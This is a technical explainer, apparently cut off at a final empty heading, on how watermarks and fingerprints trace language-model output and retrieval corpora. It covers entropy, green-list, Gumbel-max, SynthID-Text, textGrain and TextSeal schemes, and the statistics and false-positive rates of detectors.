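# Watermarks and Fingerprints for Tracing Text in Language-Model and Retrieval Systems

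## What are watermarks and fingerprints, and what are they meant to trace?

A text watermark is a signal that someone puts into a text, usually through the choice of words, so that a person with the key can later test where the text came from. The key is a secret number that determines the signal's pattern. A fingerprint identifies a text or one copy of it. Companies that run language models use watermarks to recognise their models' output, and EU law now pushes them to do so. Owners of document collections instead want to find out whether someone else's question-answering system draws on their material.

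Watermarks in other media predate those in text, and people have used them to fight piracy, measure audiences and prove ownership. Text is harder to mark because few changes to a sentence go unnoticed. Early methods used rules to replace words in finished text with synonyms. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, omits those methods, arguing that methods with access to a language model's own word probabilities consistently do better. Modern watermarks therefore depend on how a language model selects words.

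### How a language model writes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software around the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the text reaches a maximum length or the software draws a token that marks the end. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), the Google DeepMind paper on the watermark in Google's Gemini models, describes this process.

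The random draw affects the choice of word more in some places than in others. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), an explainer from the maker of the Claude models, gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". "Overcast" and "grey" are both likely continuations but "sugary" is not, and a reader would hardly care which of the two likely words came up. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right.

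Entropy measures how open such a choice is. If the candidate tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Suppose that in the weather sentence the model gives "overcast" a probability of 40%, "grey" 30%, "windy" 20% and "wet" 10%. The entropy is then about 1.85 bits, close to the 2 bits it would be if all four words were equally likely. If "Mathematica" has a probability of 99% and one other word has 1%, the entropy is about 0.08 bits, and the model will almost always choose "Mathematica".

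In the kind of watermark that Google and Anthropic use, the software computes its random numbers from a key and the last few tokens instead of taking them from an arbitrary source. Anyone with the key can later check whether the words fit those numbers. The key can affect the text only where more than one word would do, so, Anthropic explains, sums, exact program code and lightly proofread human prose carry little or no mark.

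Dathathri and colleagues note that entropy depends on the model, the prompt and the sampling settings as well as the kind of text. They report that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can lower entropy further. Two models writing on the same subject may therefore leave quite different amounts of room for a watermark.

### How a retrieval system answers

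A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. A retrieval system first looks up passages in a collection of documents, called the corpus, and gives them to the model with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides the work into an offline phase, which prepares the documents, and an online phase, which runs for every question.

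In the offline phase, software loads documents such as PDFs, web pages and Word files, extracts clean text and records details such as the web address and page number. It then cuts the text into passages, whose length varies between systems. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, suggest 300 to 500 tokens, with neighbouring passages overlapping by 10 to 15%. *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026), which describes a system for regulatory compliance, gives 500 to 800. An embedding model, which is separate from the language model and usually smaller, turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A database stores the vectors.

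When a question comes in, the same embedding model turns it into a vector, and the database returns the passages whose vectors are nearest. Many systems add a keyword search and another model that re-ranks the results. Van Duijn and colleagues recommend re-ranking the top hundred passages and sending six to twelve to the language model, which is at most 6,000 tokens at their passage lengths. The compliance system typically assembled 15,000 to 25,000 tokens. The language model then writes its answer token by token, as it does any other text.

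*Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) gives an example of what this does to the source material. A user of a financial system asks by what percentage revenue grew from 2023 to 2024. The search finds three passages: revenue was $8 million in 2023, revenue was $10 million in 2024, and the company has its headquarters in Zurich. The system answers that revenue increased by 25%, a figure that appears in none of the passages. The answer depends entirely on the documents but repeats almost none of their wording, so a mark in the wording is unlikely to carry over. A passage that the search does not return has no influence on the answer, so a mark in it cannot be detected until someone asks a question that retrieves that passage.

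### Four tracing questions

Suppose a publisher licenses its archive to three firms. Months later, a chatbot that none of them admits to running gives suspiciously well-informed answers about the publisher's subjects. The publisher might have four questions, and no single mark can answer them all.

A watermark in a model's output can help show whether that model wrote a text, provided the company behind the model applied one and will run the test. With its key, Anthropic can estimate only how likely it is that Claude had a part in a text. It cannot confirm that a human wrote an unmarked text, recognise other companies' models, or distinguish a text Claude wrote from one it heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries the mark even though all the ideas are someone else's. From a positive result, the publisher would learn which model phrased the answer, but not whose articles the answer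 was based on.

A publisher may want to know whether a chatbot uses its documents. The publisher cannot inspect the chatbot's files and can only ask questions and read the replies, so the mark has to be in the corpus and be detectable in the answers. *SENTINELRAG* (Kwok, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds entries about invented things to the corpus and later asks the suspect system about them. Such a question is called a probe.

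*Which copy or user did the text come from?* If all three licensees received the same marked archive, a successful probe shows that the archive is in the chatbot, but not who passed it on. Identifying the source requires a copy fingerprint, a mark that differs between copies or users. Kwok and colleagues generate many more invented entries than a single copy needs, so that each recipient can get a different selection. Claude's watermark is not a copy fingerprint because, according to Anthropic, neither the watermark nor its key contains anything about the user, the organisation or the conversation.

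*Has this exact text been seen before?* If the chatbot reproduces a paragraph word for word, the publisher can detect the copy without a hidden signal. It computes a content fingerprint, a short code derived from the text, and compares it with the codes of its own articles. Good content fingerprints still match after small alterations. Another option is to keep a log of the full texts and search it. A model provider that logs all its output can also use the log to check whether its model wrote something. In the method Puccetti describes, the provider searches for the most similar stored text and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The provider must therefore keep everything its users receive, which Puccetti regards as incompatible with their right under EU data protection law to have conversations erased. Content fingerprints and logs don't change the text, so they work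 on human writing too, but they recognise only what somebody has already recorded.

The word "fingerprint" can be confusing because it has several meanings. A content fingerprint is the same for every copy of a text, while a copy fingerprint is useful only because it differs between copies. Some researchers also speak of fingerprinting a model so that its developer can recognise it after someone has taken and retrained it, which is a separate problem from tracing text.

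Signed metadata is a statement of origin attached to a file. It typically contains a hash, which is a code that changes if the content changes at all, and a digital signature that shows who issued the statement. This is stronger evidence than any watermark if the file is intact. However, copying text out of the file, such as a paragraph from a PDF, leaves the metadata behind. The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) accepts that free-form text, such as a reply in a chat window, cannot carry metadata.

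Watermarks, both kinds of fingerprint, signed metadata and logs all require someone to add a signal or keep a record beforehand. Detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero need neither, and estimate from style whether a model wrote a text. Anthropic mentions two habits they may pick up, frequent use of the word "quietly" and of sentences of the form "this isn't X, it's Y". These detectors can cover text from any model, but Dathathri and colleagues warn that they do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of material and may wrongly flag text by non-native speakers more often.

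### Detection as a statistical test

A watermark detector scores how well the words of a text match the key's pattern. Any text will match it to some extent by chance, so the detector tests whether chance is a reasonable explanation for the score. The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that the text has no watermark. The p-value is the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one if that assumption is true.

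Puccetti works through a case with a simple watermark that uses the key to sort the vocabulary into a favoured and a disfavoured half before each token. Unmarked text should land in the favoured half about 50% of the time. If G of T tokens are favoured ones, the score is

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

which counts how many standard deviations the text lies above that expectation. An unmarked passage with 51 favoured tokens out of 91 has a z of 1.15 and a p-value of 0.124, so about one unmarked text in eight would score as high. A marked passage with 72 out of 100 has a z of 4.4 and a p-value of about 0.0000054, or one in 185,000. With the cut-off at z = 4, the detector flags only the second.

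The result depends heavily on length. If the marked passage had only 25 tokens and the same 72% share, z would fall to 2.2 (a p-value of about 0.014), well short of the cut-off. The EU code exempts texts under 200 tokens for this kind of reason.

Two rates describe how a detector performs over many texts. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked texts that it flags, and the detection rate is the share of marked texts that it flags. Raising the cut-off lowers both, so a detection rate means little unless it is reported with the false positive rate. Researchers commonly report the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%. That may be far too high for a service with heavy traffic, and Puccetti notes that such a provider may want fewer than one false alarm in a million human texts.

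If marked texts are rare, even a small false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. For example, if 100 of 10,000 essays are marked, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would flag 90 marked essays and 99 unmarked ones. A p-value of 0.01 therefore does not mean that a text is 99% likely to carry the mark. Anthropic writes that its method can be used to assign a probability that Claude generated a text, but calculating that probability requires both a p-value and an estimate of how common Claude's writing is among the texts being tested.

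The test can reject only the null hypothesis that the text is free of the particular mark it looks for, although Puccetti states that hypothesis as the text being human-written. Text from another company's model fits the null hypothesis as well as a human letter does, and so does some text from the marked model. Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists heavy editing, very short passages and, for some models, unusual sampling settings among the reasons Claude's own output may show no detectable mark.

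The publisher's probes call for the same reasoning, with answers in place of tokens. The null hypothesis is now that the suspect system does not contain the protected corpus, and that any answer matching an invented entry is a coincidence or a fabrication by the model. If such matches occur with probability p₀, then the p-value for m matches in n probes is

P(X ≥ m) = Σ C(n, i) · p₀ⁱ · (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = m to n

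where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i probes out of n. Kwok and colleagues measured the chance rate by putting 200 probes to each of their test systems without the marks in place. At most 1% of the answers matched, and they assumed 2% to be safe. On that assumption two matches in four probes give a p-value of about 0.002, comfortably below their cut-off of 0.01. For an earlier method, which planted false statements about real things, they measured chance matches of up to 29% and assumed 30%. Two matches in four would then have a p-value of about 0.35, and the publisher would have no case.

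## How is a watermark put into generated text?

Most text watermarks act when the software picks the next token. A pseudo-random function turns the key and the last few tokens (the window) into numbers. The same key and window always give the same numbers, but nobody without the key can tell them from random ones. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, used a window of one token for some of the schemes they tested and four for others. The window length mainly affects how well a watermark survives editing.

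The main schemes differ in how they use these numbers, and we can compare them using two earlier examples. In the sentence about the weather, "overcast" has a probability of 40%, "grey" 30%, "windy" 20% and "wet" 10%. In the sentence about Newton's Principia, "Mathematica" has a probability of 99% and some other word 1%.

### Green lists

Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced the simplest of the modern schemes in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). The favoured tokens, which the key and the window determine, make up the green list, and the rest make up the red list. A model's raw output is a score for every token, called a logit, and the software normally converts the logits l into probabilities by

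pᵥ = exp(lᵥ) / Σ exp(l_w), summed over all tokens w

The watermark adds a fixed bonus d to the logit of every green token before this conversion. If the green tokens together had probability G, they now have

G′ = G·eᵈ / (G·eᵈ + 1 − G)

If the green list covers a quarter of the vocabulary and the bonus d is 2, eᵈ is about 7.4. When many tokens are about equally likely, the bonus raises the green tokens' total probability from G = 0.25 to G′ = 1.85 / (1.85 + 0.75), or about 0.71. About 71% of the tokens in watermarked text would then be green, compared with about 25% in unmarked text, so someone who can reconstruct the lists needs only a short passage to tell the two apart.

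In the Newton sentence, if "Mathematica" is on the red list and the other word is green, G rises only from 0.01 to about 0.07. That adds very little to the green count, and it isn't worth making the sentence name the wrong book 7% of the time instead of 1%. A developer could strengthen the signal by raising the bonus to 6, but then the green word would appear 80% of the time and the sentence would usually be false.

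The bonus also changes how often the model chooses each word when all the options are acceptable. Suppose exactly one of the four weather words is green, and each is equally likely to be green. Averaged over the four cases, "overcast" falls from 40% to about 35% and "wet" rises from 10% to about 14%. Changing the key doesn't remove this shift towards less likely words, because it is present in the average over all keys.

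Later researchers tried to limit the harm to text quality. SWEET adds no bonus where the entropy is low, and MorphMark reduces the bonus where the green tokens already have little probability. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a watermark from Meta, still classes both methods as distorting because they add to the logits.

### The Gumbel-max rule

In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, described a way to mark text without adding anything to the logits. The key and the window give every token v in the vocabulary its own number uᵥ between 0 and 1. The software then picks the token with the largest value of

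uᵥ^(1/pᵥ)

When a token is likely, the exponent 1/p is small and the result stays fairly close to u. An unlikely token has a large exponent, which pushes the result towards zero unless u was already very close to 1. The example below applies this to the weather sentence, using one arbitrary set of numbers.

| Word | p | u | u^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| grey | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
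| windy | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| wet | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.006 |

The software writes "grey". "Wet" would have needed a u above about 0.93 to beat it.

It isn't obvious that this rule respects the model's probabilities, but the proof is short. Write Eᵥ = −ln uᵥ. The largest u^(1/p) then belongs to the token with the smallest E/p. If u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that Eᵥ/pᵥ exceeds some value t is exp(−pᵥt). Token v wins if its own value lands at t and every other token's value is larger than t. Adding this up over all t gives

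P(v wins) = ∫ pᵥ·exp(−pᵥt) · Π exp(−p_w t) dt = ∫ pᵥ·exp(−t) dt = pᵥ

where the product runs over all the other tokens w and the integrals run from zero to infinity. The exponents combine into −t because the probabilities sum to 1. So if one tried every possible key on the weather sentence, "wet" would win for exactly 10% of them.

The winning token tends to have a high u, and this is the signal a detector looks for. Someone with the key can later recompute u from the text, without the model. A token that wins with probability p has an average u of 1/(1 + p), whereas tokens chosen without the key average 0.5. The winner's u averages 0.77 in the weather sentence but only 0.507 in the Newton sentence, which is barely different from having no watermark.

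The drawback is that no randomness remains once the key is fixed. The same preceding text gives the same probabilities and the same numbers, and therefore the same next token. A user who sends the same prompt again or presses "regenerate" gets the same answer, word for word. Sander and colleagues also describe how the text can loop within a single answer. If a window recurs, it gives the same numbers, which tend to select the same token again, and that can recreate the window.

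### What "distortion-free" promises

A watermark is distortion-free if, averaged over all keys, each token keeps exactly the probability the model gave it:

E_k [ P(next token = v | text so far, key k) ] = pᵥ

Gumbel-max sampling leaves the probability of each word unchanged, but green lists do not. The blogger Goedecke uses this property to correct a common misunderstanding that Anthropic's watermark makes Claude write "grey" where it would otherwise have written "overcast". If the model prefers "overcast" by 80% to 20%, "grey" comes up 20% of the time with or without the watermark.

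That is correct on average over keys, but a provider normally uses one key for everything. Under Gumbel-max, about one key in five always produces "grey" after that exact text, and the rest never do. Distortion-freeness therefore does not guarantee that a hundred users who send the same prompt will see the original 80–20 split.

Over a long and varied text, a single key behaves much like many keys, because each new window gives a fresh set of numbers and the key's arbitrary biases cancel out. They don't cancel for windows that recur across many texts, such as stock phrases or the opening lines of a computer program, because the key produces the same bias every time. Dao and colleagues found a corresponding problem in detection, where some keys wrongly flag far more human text than the average across keys.

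The definition also covers only one token at a time. A stricter version requires the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x to stay the same on average:

E_k [ P(y | x, k) ] = p(y | x)

Repeated windows break this. If a window occurs twice in an answer, each of the two tokens that follow has the right probability on its own, but the sampler uses the same numbers to choose both, so they agree more often than they should. The usual fix is to keep a list of windows already used in the answer and to sample without the watermark when one recurs. This restores the stricter property but removes the signal at those positions.

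How much signal is lost that way depends on the text. Sander and colleagues skipped the repair in their main tests of TextSeal because, they said, repeats are rare with windows of three or more tokens. Their later paper, *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), gives reason to doubt this for long outputs. In written-out reasoning of up to 2,048 tokens, 16% of positions repeated an earlier window when the model was answering general questions, and 34% did when it was working on programming problems.

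The newer schemes all keep the average right and try to leave some genuine randomness in place after the key is fixed.

### SynthID-Text: a tournament between candidates

SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, randomly draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, then uses the key to choose among them in a knockout tournament. The same token may be drawn more than once. For each round, the software uses the key and the window to assign every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. In each match, the candidate with the higher number advances, and a coin flip settles ties.

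With two rounds, there are four candidates. Suppose the software draws "overcast", "grey", "overcast" and "windy", and in round one "grey" and "windy" have a 1 while "overcast" has a 0. "Grey" beats the first "overcast", and "windy" beats the second. In round two, "grey" has a 1 and "windy" has a 0, so the software writes "grey". The winning token tends to have more 1s than it would by chance, and a detector looks for these extra 1s.

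The number of candidates doubles with each round, and Dathathri and colleagues used thirty rounds, which would take more than a billion candidates per token. The software can skip the draw and calculate the outcome directly. If q is the total probability of the tokens that have a 1 in a given round, that round changes each token's probability to

p′ᵥ = pᵥ · (1 + gᵥ − q)

where gᵥ is the token's own 0 or 1. Two rounds with the numbers above, and with "wet" given a 0 and then a 1, look like this.

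| Word | Model | Round 1 number | After round 1 | Round 2 number | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 40% | 0 | 20% | 0 | 10% |
| grey | 30% | 1 | 45% | 1 | 67.5% |
| windy | 20% | 1 | 30% | 0 | 15% |
| wet | 10% | 0 | 5% | 1 | 7.5% |

With this key and window, "grey" is more than twice as likely as before. A key with the opposite numbers in round one would have raised "overcast" to 60% and cut "grey" to 15%, and averaging the probabilities under the two keys gives the original 40% and 30%. This always works because gᵥ and q in the formula both average one half over all keys, so they cancel. The balance requires exactly two candidates in a match. Larger matches give a stronger mark but distort the probabilities.

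The words in the last column still have to be drawn at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Adding rounds strengthens the mark but leaves less randomness in the choice of words. A single round can at most double a token's probability, so the wrong word in the Newton sentence goes from 1% to no more than 2%.

### textGrain: a budget for lost randomness

SynthID-Text controls the loss of variety only indirectly, through the number of rounds, while OpenAI's textGrain sets the loss directly as a number. OpenAI announced textGrain in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on October 5, 2026. Two other groups have since described how it works. Sander and colleagues rebuilt it to compare it with their own watermark, and *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) defines it formally.

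At each step, the key and the window divide the vocabulary into B blocks. They also fill a table with B rows, one for each block, and m columns with random numbers. These numbers are usually called costs, although in Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee's version the scheme favours high ones. The software then looks for a plan π, which assigns a probability to each cell of the table, and makes

Σ π(b, j) · c(b, j)

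as large as possible, where c(b, j) is the cost in row b and column j. The plan has to meet three conditions. Each row must sum to its block's original probability, each column must sum to 1/m, and the link between rows and columns must not exceed a budget:

KL( π ‖ π₀ ) ≤ β · H(p)

Here π₀ is the plan in which rows and columns are independent, so the key has no effect. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π departs from π₀. H(p) is the entropy of the next token, and β is a fraction that the developer chooses. Finally, the key selects a column. The software then uses fresh random numbers to draw a block from that column and a token from that block in the original proportions.

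A table with two blocks and two columns shows the effect. Block A contains "overcast" and "wet", and block B contains "grey" and "windy", so each block has a probability of 50%. Suppose the costs favour A in column 1 and B in column 2. The entropy of the weather sentence is 1.85 bits, so with β = 25% the key may determine 0.46 bits of the choice. Within that limit, block A can have a probability of about 88% in column 1 and 12% in column 2.

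| Word | Model | If the key selects column 1 | If the key selects column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 40% | 70% | 10% |
| grey | 30% | 7% | 53% |
| windy | 20% | 5% | 35% |
| wet | 10% | 18% | 2% |

The two columns average to the model's own probabilities, as they would with any budget, so the watermark is distortion-free whatever the value of β. β preserves variety by limiting how much entropy the key removes. Here three quarters of the original entropy remains, about 1.38 bits on average, so a second answer to the same prompt can differ from the first. At β = 0 there is no watermark. Because the budget is a fraction of each token's entropy, it is almost zero in the Newton sentence.

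Sander and colleagues tested budgets of 25%, 50% and 75%, and note that OpenAI's own settings may differ. Solving for the plan added 1 to 3 milliseconds per token in their implementation and 0.2 to 0.4 in a stripped-down one. The software can't do this work in advance because it depends on the model's probabilities.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that textGrain also has a weaker signal than Gumbel-max when the model is nearly certain of the next token, by a factor that grows with the certainty. A Gumbel-max mark can therefore remain detectable in heavily edited, low-entropy text where a textGrain mark would not. They attribute the loss to textGrain's fixed number of columns rather than to the budget, because another scheme they construct removes just as much entropy and stays detectable. Their theorems describe the limit as texts grow infinitely long, so they do not show how much detectability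 an ordinary chatbot reply loses. OpenAI says that textGrain matched or beat the alternatives it tried, including SynthID-Text, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, points out that the company gave no figures for the comparison.

### TextSeal: two keys and a coin

Meta's TextSeal keeps the Gumbel-max rule and adds a second key. Before each token, the software makes a truly random choice between the two keys, picking the second with probability α, and applies the rule with the chosen key. Each key alone leaves the probabilities unchanged on average, so the mixture does too.

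TextSeal sets α to 0.1 by default. In the weather sentence, two runs of an unmarked model would agree on the next word 30% of the time, while two runs under plain Gumbel-max would always agree. With TextSeal, they agree about 87% of the time at the default α and about 65% at α = 0.5. Whole answers repeat less often than these single-word rates suggest, because once two answers differ in one place, the text that follows usually differs too.

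The second key also helps with repeated windows. The software can use one key the first time a window occurs and the other key the second time, so it has to fall back on unmarked sampling only the third time. On a model with 27 billion parameters, Sander and colleagues found that the method added only 0.07 milliseconds per token, about 0.1% of the time the model needs, compared with about 0.4% for SynthID-Text.

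The coin flips make detection harder because nobody records their results. A detector has to score every token under both keys and average the scores, although only one key left a signal there. With evenly matched keys, averaging halves the signal but reduces the random noise only by a factor of √2, so the signal-to-noise ratio also falls by √2. TextSeal2, published by the same group in October 2026, corrects this. It merges the two keys' numbers for each token into one, instead of choosing between the keys, and blends the result with fresh random noise. A setting ρ controls the blend, from ordinary sampling at ρ = 0 to plain Gumbel-max at ρ = 1. Values of about 0.64, 0.81 and 0.93 remove roughly 30%, 50% and 70% of a token's entropy, so ρ has much the same function as textGrain's budget but doesn't require optimisation at every step. The blend comes from AutoMark, a project in which AI agents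 search for better watermarks.

At equal variety, the merged keys let a detector find 8 to 22 percentage points more of the 100-token answers than the coin did, depending on the model. Compared with textGrain, TextSeal2 did better on one model, equally well on another and slightly worse on the third.

### When a smaller model drafts the text

The schemes so far assume that one model chooses every token. To save time, providers can use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. In each round, the large model keeps the drafted tokens up to some point, discards the rest and adds one of its own. This last token has to come from a leftover distribution to keep the output true to the large model, which makes the watermark harder to maintain. Reusing the same key-dependent numbers for that token would bias the text, so the common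 solution is to draw it under a different key.

These final tokens made up 37% of the text in Sander and colleagues' experiments, so the loss was substantial. The researchers measured how many 200-token answers a detector found at a false positive rate of 0.1%, with every scheme set to the same level of variety.

| Scheme | One model | With a drafting model |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
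| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

TextSeal2 avoids most of the loss by reusing what remains of the Gumbel-max numbers after the draft has used them. When these numbers are written in the form E/p, the token with the smallest value is chosen, and the unused parts of the other values are as random as new numbers. The software can use them to select the final token without bias and under the same keys. The table somewhat understates textGrain's performance, because OpenAI has its own method for speculative decoding, which reached 84% but produced 5% fewer tokens per round. The comparison also comes from TextSeal2's developers, who had to rebuild textGrain because OpenAI had not released the code.

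### Why code, mathematics and facts carry little signal

All of these schemes work well on the weather sentence and badly on the Newton sentence. For distortion-free watermarks, this is a mathematical limit that better design cannot remove. Sander and colleagues prove that the evidence such a watermark leaves in a token can never exceed the amount by which the key reduces the token's entropy. A token with 0.08 bits of entropy can therefore yield at most 0.08 bits of evidence, even if the key determines it completely. They also found that TextSeal2 comes so close to this limit that optimising each token, as textGrain does, could improve the signal-to-noise ratio by only a few per cent.

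For Gumbel-max there is a guarantee in the other direction. Detectors usually give each token the score −ln(1 − u), which averages 1 in unmarked text. In marked text, the total for T tokens is on average at least

T + 0.645 · H

where H is the entropy of the whole text, measured with natural logarithms. The weather sentence's next word therefore scores at least 1.83 on average. For the Newton sentence the guaranteed figure is only 1.04.

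Like the Newton sentence, code and mathematics often leave little choice of the next token. A programming language dictates its brackets and keywords, and a variable must keep its name. Names, dates and quotations in ordinary prose are also fixed, so the mark in a factual article sits mostly in the wording around the facts. Sander and colleagues tested the schemes on 500 short programming problems, at the same false positive rate of 0.1%. Using the first 256 tokens, a detector identified the watermark in 39% of answers marked with TextSeal, 46% with textGrain, 50% with SynthID-Text and 55% with TextSeal2. On general questions, all four had reached 81% or more with only 200 tokens. Competition mathematics was harder still. With a drafting model in use, the best scheme reached 41% after 2,048 tokens, about ten times the length at which it had reached 89% on general questions. Rijo reports that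 OpenAI's tests of textGrain also found substantially lower detection in mathematics than in psychology.

Green lists can exceed the limit because they can change the probabilities, but doing so introduces wrong tokens. Most work on low-entropy text therefore tries to make better use of the positions where the model has a real choice. SWEET, for example, marks only tokens whose entropy is above a threshold. The detector must then identify those tokens, and the most accurate way is to run the original model over the text. This is slow and requires giving whoever runs the detector access to the model. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have instead estimated the entropy with a small stand-in model. TextSeal applies this idea during detection by giving more weight to tokens that had real alternatives, so the weighting does not affect the generated text. None of these methods can create signal where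 the model had no choice. *EntroBench* (Qin, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight watermarking methods at three levels of entropy and found that they performed inconsistently across the levels.

Watermarking also depends on temperature, a sampling setting that providers and programmers can adjust. A high temperature makes the model's probabilities more even, and a low one makes them more lopsided. Any of these watermarks is easier to embed at a high temperature. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so the random numbers have no effect and a distortion-free watermark cannot be embedded.

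### Does the watermark make the text worse?

Anthropic states that its method has no practical effect on the quality or content of what Claude writes, and that readers will not be able to tell marked from unmarked text. In the largest published test of such a claim, Dathathri and colleagues at Google sent a random share of requests to a version of Gemini with SynthID-Text switched on. They compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across a total of nearly 20 million marked and unmarked responses and found no statistically significant difference. This is strong evidence against any general loss of quality, and it comes from a live system, where the averaging over keys used in the theory is not available. But people rate only some of the answers they receive, and their ratings would probably not reveal a small rise in faulty code, or two users getting unusually similar answers.

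Sander and colleagues tested TextSeal in two ways. In the first, they ran a model with 27 billion parameters on 12 benchmarks in mathematics, code, general knowledge and common sense, with and without the watermark. At the lower of two temperatures, the model's average score was 70.6% in both cases. At the higher temperature, it was 69.1% with the watermark and 69.3% without it.

The exception was code, where the marked model scored lower on both programming benchmarks at both temperatures. On HumanEval, its score fell from 97.0% to 93.3% at one temperature and from 98.2% to 94.5% at the other. The answers that failed only with the watermark all used Python's List type without importing it, which Sander and colleagues consider a formatting slip rather than a failure of reasoning. When they repeated some of the benchmarks with other random seeds and keys, the differences between the marked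 and unmarked models were no larger than the variation from changing the seeds and keys alone.

That is reassuring about watermarks on average, but less so about any one watermark. Answers to programming problems tend to begin in similar ways, so they share windows near the start, where import lines go. One key could plausibly make the model repeatedly omit the same import line, while another could make it include that line more often than usual. The experiments don't establish that this happened, but it would be compatible with a distortion-free watermark. A provider could check for it by running such benchmarks with the key it intends to use.

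In the second test, three annotators compared each of 6,000 pairs of answers in English, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese, without knowing which answer was watermarked. The majority verdict was a tie in 79% of pairs. Among the rest, the watermarked answer won 643 and the unwatermarked one 620. Because a study can miss a difference by being too small, Sander and colleagues also tested whether they could rule out a gap of more than five percentage points. They could for all the languages together and for each one except Arabic, where they narrowly missed.

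In the same experiment, the model wrote out its reasoning before each answer, and the watermarked reasoning was about 16% longer, averaging 240 tokens instead of 207. Sander and colleagues attribute the increase to chance variation in sampling, but it appeared in all five languages, ranging from 5% in Japanese to 28% in Arabic and Hindi. The provider would pay for the extra tokens, though readers of the answers would not notice them.

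## How does a detector decide, and can its false-alarm rate be trusted?

A watermark detector gives each token a score and flags the text if the total exceeds a cut-off. The operator sets the cut-off by predicting what unmarked text would score, and the false positive rate is only as reliable as that prediction.

### Counting green tokens

Suppose someone tests a passage of 200 tokens for a green-list watermark whose lists cover a quarter of the vocabulary. The passage contains 80 green tokens, where unmarked text would have about 50. If γ is the green share of the vocabulary, the score is

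z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T) = (80 − 50) / √37.5 ≈ 4.9

On the normal curve, this corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0000005, or one in two million.

The normal curve only approximates the distribution of green-token counts, and it is least accurate for the extreme scores that matter here. The binomial distribution gives the exact probability of 80 or more green tokens, which is about 2.2 in a million, more than four times the normal curve's estimate. Dao and colleagues used this exact version when they tested green lists. The difference hardly matters for this passage, since a detector with a 1% cut-off would flag it at 66 green tokens, but it matters more to a provider that wants fewer than one false alarm in a million.

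Only 40% of the tokens in the passage are green, far below the 71% that a bonus of 2 produces where many words would fit. Even a weak watermark provides strong evidence if the passage has enough tokens.

### Adding up Gumbel-max scores

Under the Gumbel-max rule, the detector looks up each token's random number u and scores it −ln(1 − u). In the weather example, "grey" won with a u of 0.80, which scores 1.61. In unmarked text, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A score above s requires u to exceed 1 − e⁻ˢ, and the chance of that is e⁻ˢ. This is the exponential distribution with mean 1. The sum of T independent scores of this kind follows a Gamma distribution with mean T and variance T, so a total of S has the p-value

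p = Γ(T, S) / Γ(T) = e⁻ˢ · (1 + S + S²/2! + … + Sᵀ⁻¹/(T − 1)!), with the total S in the exponent

where Γ(T, S) is the upper incomplete gamma function.

Unmarked passages of 200 tokens therefore score 200 on average, with a standard deviation of about 14, and the cut-off for a 1% false-alarm rate is about 234. If every token in a marked passage has half a bit of entropy, the average score is at least 245, which has a p-value of about 0.0015. If every token is as predictable as "Mathematica" in the Newton sentence, the average is only guaranteed to be at least 207, and about 30% of unmarked passages would score higher than that.

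Other schemes use variants of this test. The textGrain detector in OpenAI's technical report adds up scores of the same form, taking u from the cell of the cost table that produced the token. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that, with a fixed number of columns, this simple sum detects the mark in very long texts whenever any test could, but that its miss rate falls more slowly than necessary as texts get longer. They propose a replacement that uses the same scores.

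### Why repeated phrases count only once

The Gamma distribution applies only if the scores are independent. The same window and token always give the same u, so a phrase that occurs twenty times in a text contributes the same scores twenty times.

Suppose one token occurs 20 times with the same window in an unmarked 200-token text. The copies' shared u has a one-in-twenty chance of being 0.95 or more, which scores at least 3 for each copy. The copies then contribute at least 60 points instead of the expected 20, raising the total to about 240, above the cut-off of 234. For texts like this one, the false positive rate would be about 8% instead of 1%.

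Detectors therefore score each combination of window and token once and ignore later copies. The same window followed by a different token counts as a new combination. Dao and colleagues trace this correction to Fernandez and colleagues, who found in 2023 that false positive rates were higher than claimed. The correction leaves fewer tokens to score in repetitive text, such as code. It does not address phrases that recur across many different texts, which cause a separate problem.

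### Length and subject

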